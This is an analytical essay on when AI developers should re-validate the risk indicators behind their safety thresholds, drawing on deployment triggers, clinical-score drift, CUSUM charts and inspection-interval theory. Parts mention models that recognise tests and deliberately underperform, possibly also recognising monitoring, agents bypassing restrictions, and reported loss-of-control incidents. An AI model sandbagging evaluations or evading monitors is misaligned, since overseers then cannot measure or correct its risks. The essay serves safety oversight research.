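OpenAI requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. This has the advantage of checking the model before its deployment changes. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its protections are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls as access widens. A modest amount of evidence about the model's behaviour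 might therefore be enough for research but far too little for internal use.

A review at the boundary between stages can miss changes within a stage. An agent might enter internal use with access to one code repository and have unrestricted access to the company's infrastructure six months later. The review re-validates the indicator only if reviewers check whether the earlier tests suit the new stage, as well as whether the safeguards are strong enough.

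### The gap before release

A trigger tied to public launch doesn't fire for a model that its developer doesn't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily use an unreleased model called Model 2 for tasks such as coding and agentic work. Anthropic found it noticeably better at many internal tasks and does not intend to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates such exploratory versions. The public learned about Model 2 because the Risk Report covered it.

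Developers have reasonable grounds for applying a lighter rule to internal use. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users, instead of the intensive red-teaming required for general release. It later explained that its main biological threat model involves large numbers of people with access to a model without safeguards, whereas a company has relatively few employees. A company can also vet its employees, monitor what they do, and withdraw a model within minutes. Fully assessing every exploratory version would take testers away from the models that matter most.

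OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly requires safeguards against misuse before a model with High biological capability is deployed externally. Until then, the model needs only security controls. For High cyber capability, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level, the highest, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. This rule mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its internal security controls because it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had Critical cyber capability.

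These reasons are much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Vetting employees doesn't help if the danger comes from the model, and internal use gives the model access that few customers would grant. In its policy, Anthropic also expects the misalignment threat to apply first to systems used extensively at major AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The August report also argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. On that view, developers should check a model for misalignment at least as carefully before they start using it internally as before they launch it publicly.

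Monitoring also can't detect problems in runs it doesn't cover. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before the Hugging Face incident the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and did not apply it to every run that used tools. It has since extended the coverage, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. That is a lot of computing, but a developer that cites its monitoring to justify a lighter assessment has to commit enough for the monitoring to work.

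Outsiders usually hear about problems late. In September, OpenAI disclosed the upload its group of agents had made in April. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the count doesn't show how serious each incident was.

Anthropic's 30-day rule should shorten the delay for internal models, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risk. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. According to a gentic.news summary of an outside analysis, it was unclear whether Anthropic had formally made the determination for Mythos Preview while the model was only in internal use. It was therefore also unclear whether the deadline, then set by an earlier version of the policy, had ever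 applied.

Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March and the company determines on 15 May that the model poses greater risk. The analysis is due 30 days later, on 14 June, after three and a half months of use. If the 30 days ran from first internal use, it would be due on 31 March. If publishing that early might reveal unreleased work to competitors, the company could complete the analysis by 31 March and publish it later.

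Outside review currently comes even later. METR's review of the August report's misalignment section appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the report's coverage date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR expects better terms in future. Under OpenAI's agreement with outside evaluators, Apollo Research will also see records of flagged behaviour. Reviewers with such access could examine how staff use a model while there is still time to restrict it.

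### Making the trigger precise

As with training methods, a developer can define a change in use relative to the last full assessment. The record of that assessment would then also list the widest conditions of use that it covers: the tools and network access, the largest number of agents working together, the groups of users, the safeguards, and who can fine-tune the model or obtain its weights. Any use within those limits can go ahead under the old assessment. A use outside them makes a check due before it starts. (The EU's Code of Practice also has criteria for access and tools.)

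Most of these limits are easy to enforce because someone has to grant the access. A company's permission system could block a model from connecting to a new tool until a reviewer has approved the wider use. Growth in scale is harder to notice because no one has to approve each additional agent. The developer needs a numerical threshold for it, such as a fourfold rise in weekly agent hours since the last assessment, which it can check in its computing logs.

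The check should depend on which assumption about deployment no longer holds. If a model gets a new tool, testers can often repeat the old test with the tool attached. If only the scale of deployment has grown, they should keep the same test and recalculate the threshold. If the model is now deployed in groups of agents, they need a new test and probably a new threat model. These take longer, so the developer should start on them when it plans the product.

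## Triggers based on detected drift

Triggers for compute, training methods and deployment all depend on someone noticing a change. A drift trigger needs only monitoring data, because an indicator is due for a check whenever it begins to behave differently, even if nobody knows why. The trigger can therefore respond to changes that nobody thought to list in advance. But it fires only after enough unusual readings have accumulated, and some serious changes produce none.

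### Three kinds of drift

Take the software indicator again, the number of hard problems that a model solves out of 45, with a threshold at half of them. It can drift in three ways:

- Input drift is a change in what developers apply the indicator to. For example, they chose the problems for models that work for minutes and now give them to agents that work for days.
- Score drift is a change in the results. Models used to solve 15 problems and now solve 21.
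- Relation drift is a change in what a result implies about the risk. A model that solved 21 problems used to be of little help in AI research. Now a model with the same score can do much of the work, because people have learned to combine many copies of it.

Only relation drift makes the indicator invalid. A threshold rests on a belief about P(*H* | *s*), the probability of harm *H* from a model with score *s*. Input drift and score drift change how often each score occurs, while relation drift changes the probability of harm at a given score. If models start solving 30 problems, the indicator still works, because the developer sees the score cross the threshold and can respond. But if models still solve 21 problems and that score now corresponds to a serious danger, the developer sees nothing unusual and continues as before.

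Input drift and score drift are still worth monitoring, because input drift often causes relation drift and score drift can be the first visible sign of it. Saturation also leads to relation drift. Once every model scores near the maximum, models that differ greatly in danger get similar scores, and the risk associated with a top score rises with each generation.

Relation drift is the hardest kind to detect, because nobody can estimate P(*H* | *s*) directly without cases of harm. Suppose an indicator implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, but the true chance has risen to 1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the old rate and 90% at the new one, so a safe decade would barely distinguish a sound indicator from one that understates the risk tenfold.

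### Clinical risk scores, where outcomes are common

Doctors also use risk scores, and they soon find out what happened to each patient. EuroSCORE uses risk factors known before heart surgery to estimate a patient's chance of dying soon after the operation. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, the score's designers used data that hospitals in eight European countries collected on 13,302 patients between September and December 1995.

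The basic check on such a score compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. *Perioperative risk scores* calls this calibration-in-the-large. A review, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, gives this comparison for 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
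| Average risk of death predicted by EuroSCORE | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Someone who monitored only the scores would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous, when it was becoming safer. If the relation between predicted risk and deaths had stayed as it was at the start of the period, a predicted risk of 7.6% would have meant that about 5.6% of patients died, but the actual death rate was half that.

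All three kinds of drift probably contributed. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of 15 years of complete national data, found that surgeons were operating on more people over 70 and that the predicted risk of older patients had risen. Yet the death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year. The study attributes this to better care and anaesthesia around the operation, and suggests that patients may also have become fitter for their age. EuroSCORE could not reflect either improvement because its designers had fixed its weights using patients from 1995.

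The drift was easy to detect because the British and Irish records cover about 30,000 operations a year. With that many, chance typically moves a death rate of 4.1% by about 0.1 percentage points, and the gap at the start was already 1.5 points. But detecting drift does little good unless someone has to act on it. The replacement score, EuroSCORE II, came only in 2012, more than ten years after the first of the British and Irish data. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its designers used data on 22,381 patients from 43 countries.

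Overestimating risk can hide bad results. Towards the end of the period, a hospital with typical patients could have had a death rate of 5% and still done better than its EuroSCORE prediction, although the overall death rate was 2.8%.

The same review describes a study by Davis and colleagues (2017) of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that begins during a hospital stay. They built several models to predict it from data on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, using methods ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Meanwhile, patients became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their use of various medicines increased. Every model increasingly overestimated the risk, so the more flexible methods did not prevent the drift.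 Even if the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, it would have been about a quarter too high by the end.

The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed. Their c-statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the injury than to one who doesn't, stayed at about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* measures ranking and calibration separately, since ranking doesn't depend on how common the event is. A risk indicator for AI could likewise keep ranking new models correctly above old ones while its threshold is wrong, so it isn't enough to check that the most capable model still gets the highest score.

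A score can also be accurate on average but wrong at the extremes. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts an event is nearly certain for a group of patients when only 75% of them have it. Developers usually set danger thresholds towards the high end of the scale, where they have the fewest AI models to check the score against.

Using a score can cause drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a tool that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart problems early. Once doctors act on its predictions, they change which patients come to harm, and so change the relation between predictions and outcomes. Similarly, if a developer adds safeguards to every model above a certain score, high scores may go with less harm than before. If the developer then concludes that high-scoring models were never dangerous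 and removes the safeguards, the harm can return.

### What developers can monitor without outcomes

The informal forecasts that replaced Anthropic's fixed safety buffer could also help a developer detect drift. Before training ends, testers would write down the range they expect for each score, and someone would later compare it with the actual score.

If each range has an 80% chance of containing the result, one in five will miss by chance. Three misses in four rounds would happen by chance less than 3% of the time, so the developer should assume that it no longer understands how training affects the score. This calculation doesn't apply to four tests in the same round, because one unexpectedly strong model can raise all four scores together. Testers could also avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the developer should judge the ranges by their width as well.

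The direction of a forecast miss helps identify its cause. A score above the forecast range may mean that the model improved faster than expected or that test questions leaked. A score below the range could mean weak elicitation, saturation, or a model that is deliberately underperforming. A miss doesn't prove relation drift, since the model may just be better or worse than people thought, but it does show where to look for drift.

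Two indicators that stop agreeing give stronger evidence of drift. If scores on an automated biology test and a trial with novices rose together across several models, and then only the automated score rises, at least one of them no longer relates to the risk as it did. The developer can conclude this without seeing a biological attack, but it still has to find out which indicator changed. If both become less valid in the same way, they will continue to agree, so the developer should choose indicators that are likely to fail for different reasons.

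The comparison can also reveal a fault that has been there from the start. While Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors, the flag rate on contractor traffic would have stayed at zero. Comparing it with the rate on ordinary traffic would have immediately suggested a fault, since contractors hired for red-teaming should have produced more flags than the public.

A model's behaviour in use gives developers data closer to the outcomes that doctors can observe. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but small violations, such as an agent bypassing a restriction, may be common enough. Suppose a model does this in 20 of 20,000 test runs, a rate of 0.1%. In 200,000 runs in ordinary use, the developer should expect about 200 violations, give or take 50, mostly because the test gave an imprecise estimate of the rate. If the developer finds 600, the test no longer represents ordinary use.

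This check works only if monitoring covers the runs and identifies the violations. It also assumes that small violations help predict catastrophic ones, which nobody has shown. Still, some abilities may be found only this way. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning from Anthropic's documents for its planned share sale that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

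A single incident can be strong evidence that an indicator is stale. For example, a developer might think there is a 10% chance that an indicator is stale, and expect a certain kind of incident with a probability of 1% a year if the indicator is sound and 20% if it is stale. By Bayes' rule, one incident raises the chance that the indicator is stale from 10% to 69%, while a year without one lowers it only to 8%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever the incident would be very unlikely if the indicator were sound. The developer should therefore re-validate after the first incident and not wait for a pattern. The Hugging Face breach was such an incident, since OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do.

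The drawback of using an incident as a trigger is that re-validation starts only after the incident has happened and the developer has noticed it. Anthropic took about three months to notice that a model under test had internet access.

### A CUSUM chart for two tests

A developer needs a rule for deciding when two indicators have stopped agreeing. The gap between them normally varies from one check to the next, so a small but lasting shift is easy to miss. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the gap's deviations from its expected value, which makes a persistent shift visible. Factories have long used these charts to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment.

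Suppose a developer has a screening test and an expert-run test of the same danger. When it last validated them, it worked out what expert-run result to expect for each screening score. The actual results differed from that expectation by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Let *x*_t be the gap at check *t*, the actual result minus the expected one, divided by 4. A positive *x*_t means that the model did better in the expert-run test than its screening score suggested. The running sum is

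*S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + *x*_t − *k*)

and the alarm sounds when *S*_t exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* comes off at every check, so ordinary fluctuations tend to bring the sum back to zero. The usual settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. In the invented example below, the screening test starts to understate the danger at check 4.

| Check | Gap in points | *x*_t | *S*_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.50 | 0 |
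| 2 | −3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | +6 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | +3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 6 | +5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 7 | +2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | +7 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 9 | +4 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| 10 | +1 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 11 | +6 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 12 | +3 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 13 | +5 | 1.25 | 5.50, alarm |

The largest gap is 7 points, less than two standard deviations, so no single check would have caused concern. From check 4 onwards the gaps average 4.2 points, or about one standard deviation, and the chart detects the shift at the tenth check after it began.

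That is close to the average delay for a shift of this size. The developer would normally keep a second sum with the signs reversed, to detect a screening test that overstates the danger. False alarms come about every 465 checks with both sums running, and about half as often with only one. The table shows the average delay for shifts of different sizes, assuming that the gaps are independent and normally distributed.

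| Shift in the average gap | Checks until the alarm | With weekly checks | With quarterly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 38 | 9 months | 9.5 years |
| One standard deviation | 10.4 | 10 weeks | 2.6 years |
| Two standard deviations | 4 | 4 weeks | 1 year |
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 9 years | 116 years |

The quarterly column is the realistic one for most developers. They can run the screening test every night, but each value of *x*_t also needs a result from an expert-run trial, which takes weeks. A delay of 2.6 years is too long to be useful when a model may be out of date within months.

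A developer that wants weekly data has to make the expert-run test smaller. Experts could grade a few of the model's answers each week instead of hundreds every quarter. Each weekly gap would be noisier, so a shift of 4 points would be less than one standard deviation and take more checks to detect. If the noise doubled, the shift would be half a standard deviation, and the chart would take about nine months to detect it, which is still much faster than 2.6 years.

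Lowering *h* also helps. With quarterly checks and *h* = 2, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 13 months and gives a false alarm about every five years. The usual setting comes from factories that take many measurements a day, and it makes little sense to tolerate a delay of years to avoid one false alarm a century. (A false alarm does have a cost, since it leads to an unnecessary re-validation.)

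Error in the estimated standard deviation is a bigger problem. A developer that has validated its tests on only eight models knows the standard deviation to within about 27%. If the true value is 20% higher than the estimate, false alarms will come about every 115 checks, four times as often as planned. Successive versions of one model also tend to share quirks, so their gaps are not independent, and a chance deviation can last for several checks. The published delays are therefore best treated as rough guides.

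An alarm shows that the two tests have diverged, but the expert-run test could be the one that changed. For example, Anthropic's virus trials varied in length, which alone could have shifted the gap. The developer should first rule out such differences, then re-validate both tests. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. A developer could apply the same sensible default from the alarm until it has finished re-validating.

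### Stale indicators that raise no alarm

A saturated score stays flat, which can be mistaken for stability. METR's time-horizon measurements saturate at about 16 hours. If a model's true horizon were 16 hours and later models doubled it every four months, it would reach 128 hours after a year. A chart of the measured horizon could still stay flat all year if the tasks can't distinguish 16 hours from 128.

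A chart can even show less variation as the test loses its value. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 5 points, but a score of 99% by only about 1. If the developer set the chart's standard deviation when models scored 50%, deviations at 99% will look tiny and the sum will stay at zero. Unusually low variation should therefore prompt a check.

A CUSUM chart that tracks the gap between the screening test and the expert-run result can detect saturation if only the screening test has reached its ceiling, because the expert-run result will keep rising and widen the gap until the alarm sounds. If both tests have reached their ceilings, the gap stays constant and the chart misses the saturation. Comparing readings with a forecast offers some protection, because a reading of 16 hours against a prediction of 128 is a large miss. The simplest remedy is to treat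 a reading at the ceiling as missing and to require a check whenever a reading is missing. METR has published its ceiling, so readers can apply this rule to its figures, but they often can't do so for a developer's private tests.

A model that recognises tests can also look stable. If it holds back equally in the screening test and the expert-run test, both scores are too low and the gap between them doesn't change. Forecasts may also fail, since testers base them on the scores of earlier models that may have held back. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use is the best of the four methods here, although a model that recognises tests may also recognise monitoring.

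The developer can also hide slow drift by recalculating the normal gap after every new model, so this baseline has to stay fixed between full re-validations.

Finally, a new route to harm may affect none of the four signs. If no test covers it, scores can keep matching forecasts perfectly, and only an incident or a person who rethinks the threat model will show that the indicator is stale. A developer can't infer from a lack of detected drift that its indicators are valid, so it still needs a backstop.

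### Faster progress that Anthropic noticed late

Formal monitoring is harder to do without because developers can't always be relied on to notice when their own progress speeds up. Anthropic has acknowledged that it sometimes doesn't notice. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

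According to the Israeli news site ynet's *אנת'רופיק מזהירה*, Anthropic admits in the amended filing that it has in the past failed to recognise a significant acceleration in its development while it was happening, and that it might again recognise one only afterwards. ynet adds that the company gave no examples and didn't attribute every such acceleration to AI. A Romanian report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, reads the passage more narrowly, as an admission that Anthropic had used AI to build new models without realising at the time how large the gain was. Without examples, outsiders can't tell which indicators failed to show the acceleration or how late the company recognised it.

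The warning that it may happen again is weak evidence, because a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to mention every risk it can think of. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 pages of the October filing. The admission about the past is stronger evidence, because it describes something that happened and reflects poorly on the company.

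The admission matters because Anthropic expects to depend on this kind of recognition soon. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes new wording in the amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has not found that any of its current models has passed this threshold, and that it is still evaluating the data. The company is also considering changing its policy to keep the development of frontier models under human control.

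To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to establish both that progress has sped up and that AI is the cause. A drift chart can help only with the first. *When AI builds itself* had already reported that delegating work to AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. But the company has also been buying more computing power, which could speed up progress too. Rijo reports that these purchases included $5.0 billion worth under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from the extra compute before it could attribute the rest to AI.

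Late detection matters more when progress is fast. If development doubled in speed and this shifted a quarterly indicator by two standard deviations, a CUSUM chart with the usual settings would take about a year to detect the change. In that year, the developer would make two years of progress at the old rate. With a shift of one standard deviation, detection would take 2.6 years, and the developer would make more than five years of progress by then. A developer that expects such an acceleration soon needs to measure its own pace monthly or weekly and write down a forecast before the acceleration begins.

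## How often to re-validate: cost against unnoticed staleness

A developer that adopts a backstop has to decide how long it should be. Frequent re-validation takes money and staff, but rare re-validation leaves a stale indicator in use for longer before anyone finds out. Engineers have a standard model for making the same choice about equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator.

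### The simplest inspection model

The model goes back to work by Barlow, Proschan and others in the 1960s. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a system that fails at a random time, where only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and each unit of time that the failure goes undetected has another. Nakagawa (1980) credits Barlow and Proschan with summarising the schedules that minimise the cost per unit of time, the measure that matters to a developer that will keep testing models for years.

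For a risk indicator, the failure is the moment it becomes stale, and the inspection is a re-validation, not just a re-measurement. Let *c* be the cost of one re-validation, *L* the number of times a year that the indicator becomes stale, *d* the loss for each year that it stays stale unnoticed, and *T* the interval in years. The developer re-validates 1/*T* times a year, which costs *c*/*T*. Staleness begins on average halfway between two checks, so each case goes unnoticed for *T*/2, a result that the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. The yearly cost is therefore about

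*c*/*T* + *LdT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c* / (*Ld*))

We can measure all costs in re-validations, so that *c* = 1. Suppose the indicator becomes stale once every two years (*L* = 0.5), and a year of unnoticed staleness does as much harm as 16 re-validations cost (*d* = 16). The best interval is then *T* = √(2/8) = 0.5 years, or six months. If the indicator becomes stale four times as often (*L* = 2), the best interval halves to three months. The inputs here and in the worked examples below are invented.

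| Interval | Re-validations, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The formula slightly overstates the loss, because an indicator that is already stale can't become stale again. An exact calculation gives a best interval of 6.6 months, which makes no practical difference.

Making the interval twice or half as long as it should be raises the total by only a quarter. The developer can therefore be wrong about *d* by a factor of four and still choose a tolerable interval. Kaio and Osaki found something similar when they compared four ways of scheduling inspections for a system that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The total costs differed by less than half a percent, and they recommended using whichever method is convenient. A simple schedule is enough if the developer knows roughly how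 fast its indicators become stale and how much that matters.

### Thorough checks and hurried checks

So far the model assumes that every re-validation finds any staleness there is. If each check catches it with probability *b*, the mean unnoticed time is *T*(1/*b* − 1/2), the same formula as for the classifier fault that went unnoticed for eleven months. A developer that checks more often but in a hurry can end up worse off:

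| | Every six months, catching 90% | Every three months, catching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unnoticed time | 0.31 years | 0.38 years |
| Re-validations, per year | 2 | 4 |
| Expected loss, per year | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.4 | 7.0 |

The hurried developer checks twice as often, but its indicator still stays stale for longer before anyone notices. Its quarterly checks would have to catch at least 58% of cases of staleness to match the slower schedule.

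In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Whether this was right depends on how much the quality of its checks improved, and Anthropic has not published anything that would let outsiders estimate *b* before and after the change. Its rule also covered evaluations in general, most of which are re-measurement.

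A developer that can't improve its checks should run them more often. Kaio and Osaki's result for imperfect inspections, rewritten in terms of *b*, multiplies the best interval by √(*b*/(2 − *b*)). If checks catch only half of cases, the best interval falls from six months to three and a half. But the total cost is then 6.9, compared with 4.4 for checks that catch 90%. Even if each of the better checks cost almost two and a half times as much, the developer could run one every eight and a half months and be no worse off. That seems a strong reason to spend on better checks before more frequent ones.

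Kaio and Osaki also show that the first interval should be longer than the later ones when inspections can miss failures. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance of a miss and no false alarms, the first inspection comes after 15.1 units of time and the rest follow every 13.4. The first interval is longer because a new system is certain to be working, while one that has passed a fallible inspection may already have failed. Similarly, a developer can wait a little longer to re-validate a new indicator after a careful initial validation than after a routine check that found no problems.

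### What an assessment costs

Developers do not appear to publish how much money or staff a full assessment requires, but the Frontier Model Forum gives rough times for some kinds of testing. Comparing a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days. Testing whether a model removes a particular bottleneck to serious harm takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need follow-up. The Forum calls simulating a whole threat scenario with human participants "extremely resource intensive" and says it may not be feasible for every model.

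The first two are mainly re-measurement, while a trial with people is much closer to re-validation. The Forum suggests running such trials periodically, rather than for each release, to assess the overall level of risk, and then applying the result to representative models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what one such study involves. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, each participant worked alone, without instruction, on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

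Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, which comes to about 22,600 hours in total, or twelve working years. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their time alone would cost around $450,000. Hong and colleagues also needed a fully equipped laboratory, an independent statistician, staff who assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, one of two funders with a seat on that board, helped pay for the trial, so the developers behind it did not each have to pay for their own.

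The models made very little difference to the main outcome. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

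Models had been outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, and the trial was a useful re-validation because it showed that those scores overstated how much a novice would gain in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For one of the tasks, for example, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Because users and tools also improve, the result isn't a worst-case estimate, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as one.

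The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the inspection model, twelve working years of effort therefore gave a *b* of 0.36 for a doubling. A yearly trial of the same quality would leave a doubling unnoticed for 2.3 years on average. A repeat should probably count the steps that people complete, as the authors recommend, because so few people finish the tasks.

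The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 while it was under way, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. No trial of the same kind with later models appears to have been published.

A reporting delay of *D* years adds *L* × *d* × *D* to the yearly loss, whatever the interval. With the earlier inputs, a 180-day delay adds 3.9, as much as everything else in the six-month schedule combined. The funders may have learned the results sooner, but anyone who relied on the publication had to wait. Releasing a short early summary would therefore help, even if the full analysis takes months.

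Automated tests avoid most of these costs, but they should get more expensive as models improve. To test whether a model can do a task that takes a person 16 hours, testers must first time people doing such tasks. With 50 tasks and three people on each, that takes 300 hours of work for two-hour tasks, 2,400 for 16-hour tasks and 19,200 for 128-hour tasks, which approaches the size of the novice trial. Running the model also costs more, because long tasks need long runs and good elicitation often means many attempts at each.

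The best interval lengthens as *c* rises. If re-validation becomes four times as expensive and nothing else changes, the best interval doubles, which is uncomfortable because the systems under test are becoming more capable at the same time. This result changes only if *L* or *d* rises too, as both probably would.

### How metrology sets its intervals

Laboratories that calibrate scales, thermometers and other instruments can't know in advance how quickly each one will drift either, so they choose a first interval and then adjust it based on what they find. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published jointly by the international bodies for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML), covers both steps. Its methods for adjusting the interval include the "staircase" and the control chart.

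With a staircase, the laboratory lengthens the interval after each check that finds the instrument within tolerance and shortens it after each check that doesn't. The sizes of the steps determine where the interval settles. If a developer lengthens its interval by a fifth after each re-validation that finds the indicator sound, and halves it after each one that finds the indicator stale, the interval will settle around the length at which 21% of checks find staleness. In the six-month example, 22% of checks find staleness at the best interval, so this rule would come close to that interval without an estimate of *L*.

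With a control chart, a laboratory instead uses the readings to estimate how fast an instrument is drifting, and recalibrates it before the drift becomes too large. Developers could treat saturation the same way. If models score 74% on a test and gain 8 points every six months, they will reach 90% in about a year. A developer that regards the test as uninformative above 90% should have a replacement ready before then.

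The guide's revised edition came out in 2022. During the final round of comments, the drafters added a note that laboratories can keep their measurements traceable through process controls and intermediate checks as well as periodic calibration (OIML, *Revision of D 10*, 2022). A developer's screening test serves much the same purpose as an intermediate check.

To adjust intervals in this way, a developer would need to keep a record of every re-validation, including those that found nothing wrong. The record should give the date, the version of the indicator and its threshold, and what the reviewers found before they corrected anything. If the indicator was stale, the reviewers should estimate when and why it became stale, and list the decisions that relied on it in the meantime. The developer can estimate *L* from these entries and *c* from the hours that staff spent. To estimate *b*, the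 developer can plant faults, for example by including a model trained to underperform, and count how many the reviewers find.

A metrology laboratory can calibrate hundreds of similar thermometers and learn quickly how they age, but a developer that re-validates an indicator every six months has only eight results after four years. If the indicator was stale at two of those eight checks, the true rate of staleness per check could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Developers would have to pool their records across indicators, and preferably across companies, to learn much.

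The second advantage is that a thermometer can be compared with a reference standard of known accuracy. For a risk indicator, the closest substitute is a trial like the one with novices, which can itself be wrong. If reviewers kept missing that an indicator had gone stale, a staircase would lengthen the interval after each mistaken pass. The developer should therefore set a maximum interval that good results cannot extend.

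### Losses, rates and who pays

The most troublesome input is *d*, the chance that a stale indicator leads to a catastrophe within a year multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. There are no data on either the chance or the harm. If reasonable estimates of *d* range from 1.6 to 160, the best interval ranges from 19 months to just under two months. For someone who regards the possible harm as practically unlimited, the formula implies re-validating continuously, which is impossible.

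A developer can instead limit the probability that the indicator is stale, which avoids having to price the harm. Nakagawa did this for his standby generator, checking it often enough to keep the probability that it had failed when needed below a set bound. If staleness arises at a constant rate *L*, the probability that the indicator is stale is highest just before a check, when it equals 1 − e^(−*LT*). To keep it below 10% with *L* = 0.5, the developer must re-validate at least every two and a half months. This limit is easier to explain to a board or a regulator than a price on catastrophe. But someone still has to choose the 10%, which in this example is equivalent to setting *d* at 90.

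The three threshold revisions that Anthropic made between its February and August reports provide a little public evidence about *L*. Anthropic described the April revision as a clarification that didn't significantly change the substance. In May it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", which corrected the kind of fault re-validation should find. Excluding the April revision leaves two corrections in just under one threshold-year (two thresholds for nearly half a year each), so *L* would be about 2. With only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from one in four years to nearly eight a year. Still, the three-month interval in the earlier example looks no less realistic than the six-month one.

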